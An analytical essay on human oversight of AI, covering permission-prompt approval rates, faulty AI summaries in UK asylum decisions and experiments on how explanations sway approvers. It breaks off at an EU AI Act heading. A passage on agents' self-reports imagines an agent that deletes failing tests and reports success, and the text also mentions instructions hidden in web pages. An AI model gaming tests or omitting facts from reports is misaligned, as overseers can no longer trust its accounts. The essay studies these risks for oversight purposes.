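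*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a radiation overdose at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, quickly corrected it and turned on the beam. The machine paused, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed P, and the beam came on again as the patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up to look for help. He died five months later. Simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second instead of the prescribed 180.

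Habit explains why she pressed the key so fast, but a more attentive operator might well have pressed it too, because the display showed that the patient had received almost nothing. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she had no other way to check. Three weeks later she got the same message while treating another man. This time the intercom was working, and she heard him moaning and ran into the room. The sound gave her evidence independent of the display and probably spared him a second burst, but he died as well.

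The hospital's physicist then worked with her to reproduce the fault. It appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as people do after entering hundreds of them. Practice had made her more likely to trigger the fault and less likely to stop at the message.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Programmers who use AI agents now answer permission prompts throughout the workday. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had already written about "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

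A high approval rate does little by itself to show that users approve requests without checking them, though people often cite it as proof. Most of the requests may be sound. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A careful user refuses all 10, plus 20 harmless ones that look suspicious. A bored user refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97 percent, but the bored user will usually stop none of the dangerous requests.

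Telling these users apart requires knowing what share of known-bad requests they refuse. Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each tester's coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The share was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, as habituation would predict. Real users refuse 3 percent of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at a similar rate, those who had seen 50 or more prompts were barely better than the bored user at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

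Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. That figure, too, is hard to judge without knowing how many harmless commands the check blocks. The testers were in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been more careless than people at work. However, the dangerous commands were easier to catch because anyone who read the prompt could see the danger. The test therefore measured only *c* in the catch-rate formula, and people would catch even fewer commands whose danger is not visible in the prompt.

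*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had acted without asking, typically because the user had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information, so attention alone would not have helped much. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user who approves it permits whatever code the script contains.

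The same Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may find a plan easier to judge than a command because they know what they want done. Some of these rejections are probably changes of mind, so the figure does not show that users catch errors in plans. But it suggests that a trusting or careless disposition does not fully explain why they refuse so few commands.

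Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to review its actions more carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. The difference was not significant. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 percent) than those who had not (43 percent). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear of and how many requests they approve. The survey relied on developers' own reports of their habits, and its sample does not represent developers in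 general.

Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and small-team users of Claude Code in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the 13.6 percent figure, because someone examining one important change is in a different position from a tester clicking through a fiftieth prompt. But the experiment did not test that kind of review, so the recommendation needs separate evidence.

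## Summaries that stand in for the record

In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, anyone who read the prompt carefully could see that the command was dangerous. An approver who works from a summary may miss the danger even if she reads carefully, because the summary may leave out a fact that should have led her to refuse.

Omissions from a summary are harder to catch than false statements. A reader can look for the passage a false statement came from, or notice that it conflicts with another document, but an omission leaves her nothing to look up. Omissions also take longer to check for. She can verify ten statements by finding ten passages, but to verify that the summary left out nothing important she has to read the whole record, so the summary saves her no time.

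### One dropped sentence

Suppose an asylum applicant tells an interviewer that the police detained him after a demonstration and released him two days later, and that he then spent eight months in the capital before fleeing the country. He adds that he never left his cousin's flat in those months, because the police kept coming to his mother's house to ask where he was.

Every statement in the summary is true, but it omits that last sentence. The caseworker reads that he lived in the capital for eight months after his release, infers that the police had lost interest in him, and refuses the claim. If she had read the omitted sentence, she would have taken those eight months as evidence that the police were looking for him and granted the claim.

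A summary of the same invented interview could go wrong in three other ways.

| Fault | Transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | He hid for eight months because the police were looking for him | He lived in the capital for eight months |
| Change of tone | Officers beat him until he could not stand | He reports some rough treatment |
| Over-generalisation | One man from the demonstration went home safely | Other demonstrators went home safely |
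| Invention | Nothing about a passport | He left on his own passport |

A caseworker who has only the summary might still notice the last three errors. "Rough treatment" is vague enough to make her wonder what happened, and the claim about "other demonstrators" might make her ask how he knows. The invented passport may conflict with a travel document elsewhere in the file. But nothing about "lived in the capital for eight months" suggests that a sentence is missing.

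In the catch-rate formula, an omission adds to *q*, the share of faults that the approver's information hides, if she reads only the summary. If she also reads the transcript, the fault is in what she reads, and catching it depends on her attention.

### How often summaries change the tone

Tone is easier to measure than omission, because a program can label two texts as positive or negative without identifying which facts matter. For *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues had six language models summarise 1,000 broadcast news interviews and 1,000 Amazon product reviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26 percent of cases, averaged across the six models.

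An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks these changes down for four of the six models. Nearly all were a single step, such as positive to neutral. Reversals between positive and negative occurred in at most 4 percent of review summaries and under 1 percent of interview summaries.

Some of the changes may also be labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' own star ratings 92 percent of the time. If it mislabelled 8 percent of the originals and, independently, 8 percent of the summaries, about 15 percent of pairs would seem to change tone even if none did. Three of the four models in the earlier version had rates of 14.5 to 16 percent on the reviews. The errors are probably not independent, since a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is too, so the share of false changes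 should be lower than 15 percent, but the 26 percent figure is probably still too high.

A change of label can even be an improvement. In one of the paper's examples, a customer praises a tablet at length, lists its faults and ends by saying they are returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled the summary, which mentioned the return, negative. Most shoppers would probably consider the summary fair.

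Alessa and colleagues also found that about 10 percent of summaries matched the first third of the text noticeably better than the middle third. This finding is more directly relevant to omission, because people do not always mention the most important fact first. An asylum applicant may reach it only after an hour of questions.

Instructing one model, Llama 3, to be an unbiased summariser and not to alter the sentiment made little difference to how often it changed the tone. The rate rose from 14.5 to 15.2 percent on reviews and fell from 21.9 to 21.0 percent on interviews. The researchers tried 18 remedies in all, and none worked in every case.

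### The purchase experiment

The researchers then tested whether a change of tone affects what people decide. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, they recruited 70 people and chose products whose summaries had drastically changed the tone of the reviews. Participants read either the original reviews, which were neutral or negative, or the summaries, which were wrongly positive. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for those who read the originals. The university and the paper both describe this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, which means that those who read the summaries were about 62 percent more likely to say they would buy.

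The experiment shows that a summary with the wrong tone can change a decision, but not that summaries usually do, because the researchers chose these summaries for their errors. In the earlier version's figures, only about 4 percent of summaries made a neutral or negative review sound positive. If the other 96 percent had no effect on buyers, summaries would raise purchases by little more than one percentage point overall. But the models more often made positive reviews sound neutral, which would presumably put some buyers off.

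One anonymous reviewer complained that the paper never compared the models with human summarisers, who also choose what to emphasise. Alessa and colleagues conceded this in their published replies but argued that companies use language models at a scale where human summarisers are infeasible. That answer is reasonable for a shopping site but weaker for an asylum claim, where a caseworker could read the transcript instead.

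All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so we cannot infer from the study how often a current model changes the tone. But newer models do not necessarily preserve tone better. The two newest, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, both from 2025, changed the tone of 42 and 46 percent of the interviews, while the older four changed 22 to 26 percent.

### When the reader also has the source

Participants in the purchase experiment saw either the summary or the original. A rule could instead require approvers to have both, so that the original might correct the summary. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with 2,004 American adults in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They registered their main hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a chance result afterwards.

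Each participant looked at a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the twelve results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary. The researchers had told GPT-4o to write about only the benefits or only the harms, and to use nothing beyond the results on the page. Everyone therefore had the same facts, and the summary was flawed only in omitting half of them.

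People's attitudes still moved towards the summary they saw. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw a summary of the benefits were 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and those who saw a summary of the harms were 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person to roughly the 60th percentile. Summaries of harms also moved people's intentions and policy views by about a third of a point, but summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

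People who had a summary did not spend a significantly different amount of time on the page from those who did not. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the summary did not work simply by holding people's attention for longer. But the pages with summaries were 100 words longer. If people spent about the same time on a longer page, they may have given the results themselves less attention.

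An approver with a duty to decide correctly would presumably read more carefully than these participants, who had nothing at stake and typically finished the study in under five minutes. The participants also could not click on the results to read more. A shift of this size would seldom change the decision in a clear case, though it might in a close one. The experiment used deliberately one-sided summaries, so it measures the effect of a bad summary, not how often one occurs.

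### The British asylum tool

The British Home Office now uses AI summaries in asylum decisions, where far more is at stake. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the caseworker who decides the claim. A second tool finds and summarises policy information about the applicant's country. Both run on GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions. The caseworker can therefore rely on the same model's summaries for both the applicant's story and the conditions in their country.

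The department tested the first tool in two of its units in 2024. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers logged 334 cases with summaries, while a comparison group logged 95 without. Those with summaries spent 23 minutes less reviewing the transcript, a saving of 32 percent, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

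Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker did, and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. This protected the applicants in the pilot, but it also meant that the pilot could not test whether caseworkers would notice the faults. The department then checked the quality of a sample of decisions and found similar results in both groups. That is reassuring about summaries that specialists have approved, but it provides little evidence about the 9 percent they removed.

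The pilot's evidence on over-reliance came from 11 interviews. None of the interviewees felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, or that it could. They may have been right, but people are not always good judges of what influences them. In a separate survey, 23 percent of the pilot's users were not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people answered, so this was probably six caseworkers.

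### Whether the caseworker reads the transcript

The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. A member of Parliament had just asked what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In a written answer titled *Asylum* (2026), the minister, Alex Norris, replied that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding. He added that quality checks assess whether caseworkers considered every document, and that the department was setting out arrangements for feedback and continuing evaluation. He did not mention checking each summary before use, the step that had kept the faulty ones from reaching caseworkers in the pilot.

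The department has kept to this position. In October a spokesperson told WIRED that the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

Critics such as Alsherif and Deen (2026) reply in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament, that the tools shape what a caseworker sees because they generate the text the caseworker reads before deciding. Requiring a human to sign off the decision does not change that. They also say that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to check the AI's output against the original material. This and the minister's answer can both be true, because a person can read a summary and then a transcript without comparing them. Xu's experiment suggests that someone who reads the summary first may also give less weight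 to what it left out.

The 23 minutes saved are awkward for the Home Office because caseworkers would otherwise have spent them reviewing the transcript. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, concludes that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. This slightly overstates the problem. A caseworker who returns to a case after some time has to refresh her memory, and users in the pilot said the summary helped them do this. If it replaced only a second reading, little was lost. A caseworker who already knows the outline from the summary can also read the transcript faster.

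But some of the time saved probably did come from less thorough reading. To keep the pilot simple, the designers had left references to the transcript out of the summaries. Some interviewees said that this was why they saved hardly any time, presumably because they had tried to find the summary's statements in the transcript. The caseworkers who checked most carefully may therefore have saved the least time, in which case the average saving of 23 minutes came mainly from those who checked less. The evaluation did not measure how much of the transcript anyone read.

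### What the live checks found

After the rollout, Home Office specialists checked only a sample of the summaries. Illingworth took the results from the department's replies to freedom of information requests.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists checked | All | 203 |
| Summaries that failed | 9% | 45 (22%) |
| Could missing information alone fail a summary? | Yes | No |
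| Did caseworkers get unchecked summaries? | No | Yes |

Another 139 of the 203 passed, leaving 19 unaccounted for. If the department chose the sample at random, the true failure rate is probably between about 16 and 28 percent, well above the pilot's 9 percent. If specialists picked summaries that already looked doubtful, the rate for all summaries could be much lower. The two standards also differ, so the comparison is rough.

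The difference in standards matters most for omission. In live use, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score its relevance, which covers whether it left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score is not enough to fail it. A specialist could still fail such a summary by judging it not useful. But the summary of the invented interview, which leaves out one sentence, would probably pass because it is accurate and a caseworker would find it a useful guide to the case.

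Open Rights Group says that specialists checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July. That figure seems to be an estimate. According to Illingworth, the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, but it handles about 17,500 cases a month, or roughly 70,000 in four months, and the 203 summaries checked are about 0.3 percent of that. A sample of 203 is large enough to estimate an overall failure rate, but checking it does not help applicants whose faulty summaries fall outside it.

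Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If roughly 22 percent of summaries were faulty, caseworkers must have seen thousands of them. The low number of reports could mean either that they seldom noticed the faults or that they noticed, went back to the transcript and did not report them. The Home Office could find out by giving trained caseworkers some old cases with known omissions in the summaries and counting how often they reach the wrong decision.

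Applicants are best placed to notice an omission because they know what they said. They can correct the transcript of their interview, but they cannot see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that it used AI. Showing them the summary would give the caseworker a check that does not depend on the tool or on her own reading. It would also take time, and some applicants would need a translation or a lawyer's help.

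The borders inspector, who monitors the Home Office, found last year that one of the two tools had "varied" effectiveness and reliability, WIRED reported. In October 2026 the inspector was gathering information on the tools while choosing topics for next year's inspections. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations.

### Agents that report on their own work

The asylum tool summarises a conversation between two people. When an AI agent finishes a task, it usually summarises its own work for the person who has to accept it.

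Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug so that all the tests pass. The agent fixes most of it, deletes the two tests that still fail, and reports that all tests now pass. Like the asylum summary, the report is true. The programmer may notice the missing tests by reading the list of changed files, but will accept the work after reading only the report. A long task can produce thousands of lines of changes and logs, however, and people use agents largely to avoid reading that much detail.

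An agent's mistakes are also more likely to carry over into the report if the agent writes it than if a separate model does. If the agent wrongly believes that a folder contains old backups, it will delete the folder and then report that it removed old backups. A different model summarising the log might make the same mistake, but it would not start from the agent's belief. And if training rewarded the agent for winning approval, it may have learned to leave out information that makes people refuse.

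Laboratories can measure how often this happens by comparing an agent's report with the log of its actions. False statements are easier to count than omissions. To count omissions, somebody has to decide which events in the log the user would have wanted to know about, just as the Home Office's specialists have to decide which facts in an interview matter. Counting only false statements would not reveal any problem with the report about the deleted tests.

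The choice of denominator can also make a large difference. Suppose something goes wrong in 50 of 1,000 tasks, and the agent doesn't mention it in 25 of those 50. Only 2.5 percent of all its reports are misleading, but a user who depends on the reports to learn about failures misses half of them. Anyone who finds such a percentage in a system card, the document a laboratory publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, needs to know whether it is a share of all reports or only of reports on tasks that went wrong.

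Users can make omissions easier to catch by asking fixed questions, such as whether the agent deleted or skipped any tests. An agent that did either must then admit it, leave the answer blank or state something false. The user will notice a blank, and can check a false answer against the log in seconds. But the questions cover only the failures someone thought to ask about.

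## Explanations that persuade whether or not the answer is right

An approver who doubts a proposal can ask the system to explain it. But an agent that proposes deleting a folder would probably say that copies exist elsewhere even if it was mistaken about them, and the explanation would sound just as convincing.

A useful explanation should raise acceptance of correct answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. The difference between the two acceptance rates measures the approver's *discrimination*. For example, a hypothetical approver who accepts 70 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones has a discrimination of 30 points. Someone who accepts everything, or flips a coin each time, has a discrimination of zero.

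| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Correct decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | Correct decisions if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 65% | 69% |
| Persuasive explanation | 85% | 55% | 30 points | 65% | 81% |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 75% | 79% |

The persuasive explanation adds 15 points to the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers, so discrimination stays the same. If the AI is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the approver makes more correct decisions because there are more right answers to accept. In that case the approver also makes more correct decisions than with the informative explanation, but accepts nearly twice as many wrong answers.

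An organisation that judged explanations by overall accuracy would choose the persuasive one, which is usually a mistake for an approval step. If 900 out of 1,000 proposals are sound, reviewers given the informative explanation refuse 45 more good proposals and approve 25 fewer bad ones than reviewers given the persuasive one. The informative explanation is better if a bad approval does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

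### People who cannot check the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both acceptance rates. They recruited 125 high school graduates online and showed each an AI's answers to eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Most participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems.

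One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw a reasoning trace (the text a model generates while working towards an answer), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
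| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with every kind of explanation than with none, and the full trace helped as much as the two-sided explanation. Participants who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than these figures support. They conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell the difference.

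People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw the two-sided explanation, and this matters most when approving a wrong answer is dangerous. But each rate is based on only about 100 judgments, so the seven-point advantage over an answer with no explanation could easily be chance. Even the best groups judged only 60 percent of the answers correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

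Participants were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They accepted 87 percent of the answers whose traces they rated helpful, and judged 56 percent of those answers correctly. When they rated a trace unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent of the answers and judged 67 percent correctly. Confusing traces more often came with wrong answers, so the confusion was a useful warning that developers might remove by making traces easier to read.

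Two-sided explanations have a drawback, because arguments against a right answer can also persuade people. In the exam experiment, people accepted fewer right answers with the two-sided explanation than with the one-sided one. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were. Arguments for or against an answer shifted the ratings, even though people hardly need help with such questions. Language models' ratings shifted too, which is a problem for plans to have a second AI read the first one's explanation or judge a debate between other AIs.

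Plainer wording would not necessarily make explanations safer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 320 people predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about the person. Three-quarters of them also saw an explanation written in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

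Reliance did not rise and accuracy did not fall as the language became more persuasive, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Only the neutral explanations led people to follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did, perhaps because the most extreme ones put people off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. This is weak evidence that explanations leave accuracy unchanged, because the AI was right about 70 percent of the time, so following both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often would have raised accuracy by only two points. An exploratory analysis suggested that reliance increased at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones.

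### Laypeople, physicians and a skin photograph

A larger experiment tested explanations from an AI that was usually right. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with help from an AI that was right about 10 of them. The help came either at the start or later. Some people saw only the AI's label and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the label, similar images with the same label, or an explanation written by a language model.

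| Shown to laypeople | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

There were only two possible answers, so each point of accuracy lost when the AI was wrong is a point of added agreement with its mistake. Compared with the bare label, the written explanation raised agreement with right answers by 4.8 points and with wrong ones by 6.5. It fails the discrimination test, yet it produced the largest gain in overall accuracy. If these effects held at other levels of AI accuracy, the written explanation would produce lower overall accuracy than the bare label only when the AI was right less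 than about 58 percent of the time. With an AI as accurate as this one, the bare label is better only for someone who thinks following a wrong label is nearly four times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

The written explanations tended to cite features that were unclear or only partly present, and rarely invented any. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and its explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves. A layperson who checked the photograph could see the mismatch and become more confident in the wrong answer.

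The study also tested 153 primary care physicians on the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* covers the study's publication in Nature Medicine in August 2026. In it, lead author Orson Xu suggests that experts evaluate an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced person the explanation may become part of the evidence.

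That is plausible, but the physicians' results support it less than they seem to. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right in only 11.5 percent of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would get the same score. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that more of them deferred fully to the AI. But they counted as deferential anyone who was right only when the AI was right, which includes people who ignored its bad advice and made a different mistake. By the same imperfect measure, physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, and the increase was largest, at 19 points, with written explanations.

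### When the explanation cancels the benefit of the advice

Expertise made no clear difference in an experiment on judging innovations. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, had 228 people screen 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform for social entrepreneurs. The researchers classed 72 of the screeners as experts because they worked for, sponsored or reviewed for the platform. Some screeners worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, with or without a written rationale.

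On subjective criteria, screeners followed recommendations with explanations 12 points more often than those without explanations. On factual criteria, the explanations made no significant difference. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts. This may be because a screener can check a factual requirement against the application but has no quick way to check a subjective judgment.

Following advice more often does harm only when the advice is bad. A later version of the paper, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that recommendations improved decisions when given without explanations but not when given with them. The explanations made screeners especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, even when it should have advanced. The team's conference abstract, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage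 Innovations*, reports a milder result: both kinds of advice beat unaided screening, and adding explanations made no further improvement. In all versions, explanations made screeners more compliant, but it is less certain that they cancelled the whole benefit of the advice.

In this experiment, a decision was considered good if it matched the judgment of four human experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the paper by the consultancy Okoone. That standard is reasonable for entries at such an early stage, but nobody knows which of the rejected ideas would have worked. Disagreeing with the panel is also less clearly an error on subjective criteria, where the explanations had their effect.

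### Links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that links to sources did better than explanations. In their experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links.

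Explanations raised people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links raised reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and lowered reliance on wrong ones. Links therefore pass the discrimination test. A link leads to text that the AI did not write, so it can give the reader some independent evidence. But the AI still chooses which links to show, and the reader has to open them. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rarely opened the links.

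Some of the explanations contradicted themselves, and people who saw these relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, so it can warn them that the answer may be wrong. Better models will presumably contradict themselves less often. If their contradictions disappear faster than their mistakes, the remaining mistakes will be harder to notice.

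### The cost of checking

Explanations can also take attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), researchers tracked the eyes of people deciding whether to accept an AI's changes to a shift plan. When given an explanation, participants looked more at it and less at the plan. They broadly welcomed the explanations, but these had no significant effect on how much advice they accepted or how confident they were.

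Whether to look at the plan is partly a question of cost. Let *w* be the approver's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the harm from approving a wrong answer, and *k* the cost of a check that would find the fault. Checking is worthwhile when

*w* × *L* > *k*

Suppose a wrong approval would lose 200 minutes of work, the approver thinks there is a 10 percent chance of one, and a check takes 30 minutes. The expected loss is 20 minutes, so she skips the check. An explanation that shortens the check to two minutes makes it worthwhile. An explanation that only sounds good might lower her estimate of the chance of error to 1 percent. Her expected loss would then be two minutes, so she would skip even a three-minute check.

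*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people only as far as it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations do not allow this. For example, an AI that says 8,633 is not prime can explain that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Finding those factors by hand can take two dozen divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication. An AI that says 8,641 is prime might explain that no smaller number except 1 divides it. This is true, but checking it by hand takes the two dozen divisions.

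Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations helped with one kind of task but not another. They first gave 27 students visual puzzles that involved working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The students were right 37 percent of the time on their own, 50 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 49 percent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose when they saw the explanation, but not when they saw only the answer. In a second experiment with 100 students, explanations again gave no significant benefit over the answer alone.

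The third experiment used verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test. Eighty students answered ten questions each, and the AI was right about six of them.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
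| A human expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations improved both kinds of decision, and students who saw them were more accurate than the AI alone. The results may differ from those for the puzzles because these explanations were easier to check. A reader can compare a verbal argument with the question line by line, and may notice the flaw in a bad one. To check a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate it back into shapes, which may be nearly as hard as solving the puzzle.

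However, the experiments also used different models. ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations for the logic questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those for the puzzles and sometimes needed help counting the shapes. The improvement on wrong answers was measured on only four questions, so a few unusually revealing explanations could account for it. Even with those explanations, the students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

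Explanations can also help specialists who have the evidence in front of them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy when the AI gave only its predictions and 82.7 percent when it also explained them. A dermatologist knows what the feature mentioned in an explanation should look like and can check for it. Accuracy rose for 34 of the 76 and fell for 20.

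### Reasons that did not produce the answer

An explanation can be persuasive, and even correct, without describing how the system reached its answer. In the exam experiment, one model produced the answers and a different one wrote the arguments for them afterwards, so the arguments could not have been a record of the first model's reasoning. Yet 83 percent of the time, participants rated the arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent for the first model's actual trace.

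The trace may not be a reliable record of how the model reached its answer either. Palod and colleagues cite several studies on this, including a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Palod and colleagues also say that leading AI companies show users what seem to be summaries of the traces, so an approver may be reading a summary of an already unreliable record.

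Whether an approver needs to know how the AI reached its answer depends on what she wants to find out. She can confirm that 89 × 97 equals 8,633 without knowing how the AI found the factors. But if she wants to know whether an agent recommended a supplier for its prices or because of an instruction hidden in the supplier's web page, she needs the real reason, which she can't learn just by confirming that the prices are low.

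### Experts who cannot redo the work

The cost-of-checking account predicts that expertise protects approvers only where they can use it to check something. For example, an engineer who has to approve a bridge design that an AI chose after thousands of simulations can confirm in an hour that the loads add up and the steel meets the building code. But she cannot rerun the simulations, and the explanation may not reveal that they left out a dangerous wind pattern. On that point she is in much the same position as the laypeople who looked at moles, and an explanation in her own professional vocabulary may persuade her more than it would an outsider.

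None of these experiments tested quite that situation. The exam experiment provides some indirect evidence, because participants said how well they knew each problem. Those who knew the answer judged 80 percent of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation, while those who could not solve the problem judged 47 percent correctly without an explanation and 59 percent with the full trace, the most useful explanation. The groups were small, but explanations fell far short of making up for being unable to solve the problem. The physicians who struggled to name skin diseases are perhaps the nearest case among professionals. Their accuracy rose most with the label alone and least with the written explanation, although that difference was not significant.

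An approver who relies on the AI for information would do better to ask for something she can check than for a longer explanation. If an agent asks to delete a folder, for example, it can tell her where the backup copies are, and she can compare their dates and file sizes with the originals in a minute or two. If it explains instead that the company normally backs up such folders, she still doesn't know whether anyone backed up this one.

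## What rules requiring a human decision say about information

A law could require AI systems to give approvers information they can check. Most laws and policies that reserve a decision for a human specify who decides, and let whoever builds or buys the system choose what that person sees. A few also regulate what the approver is told, but usually about the AI system rather than the case she is deciding.

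### The EU AI Act

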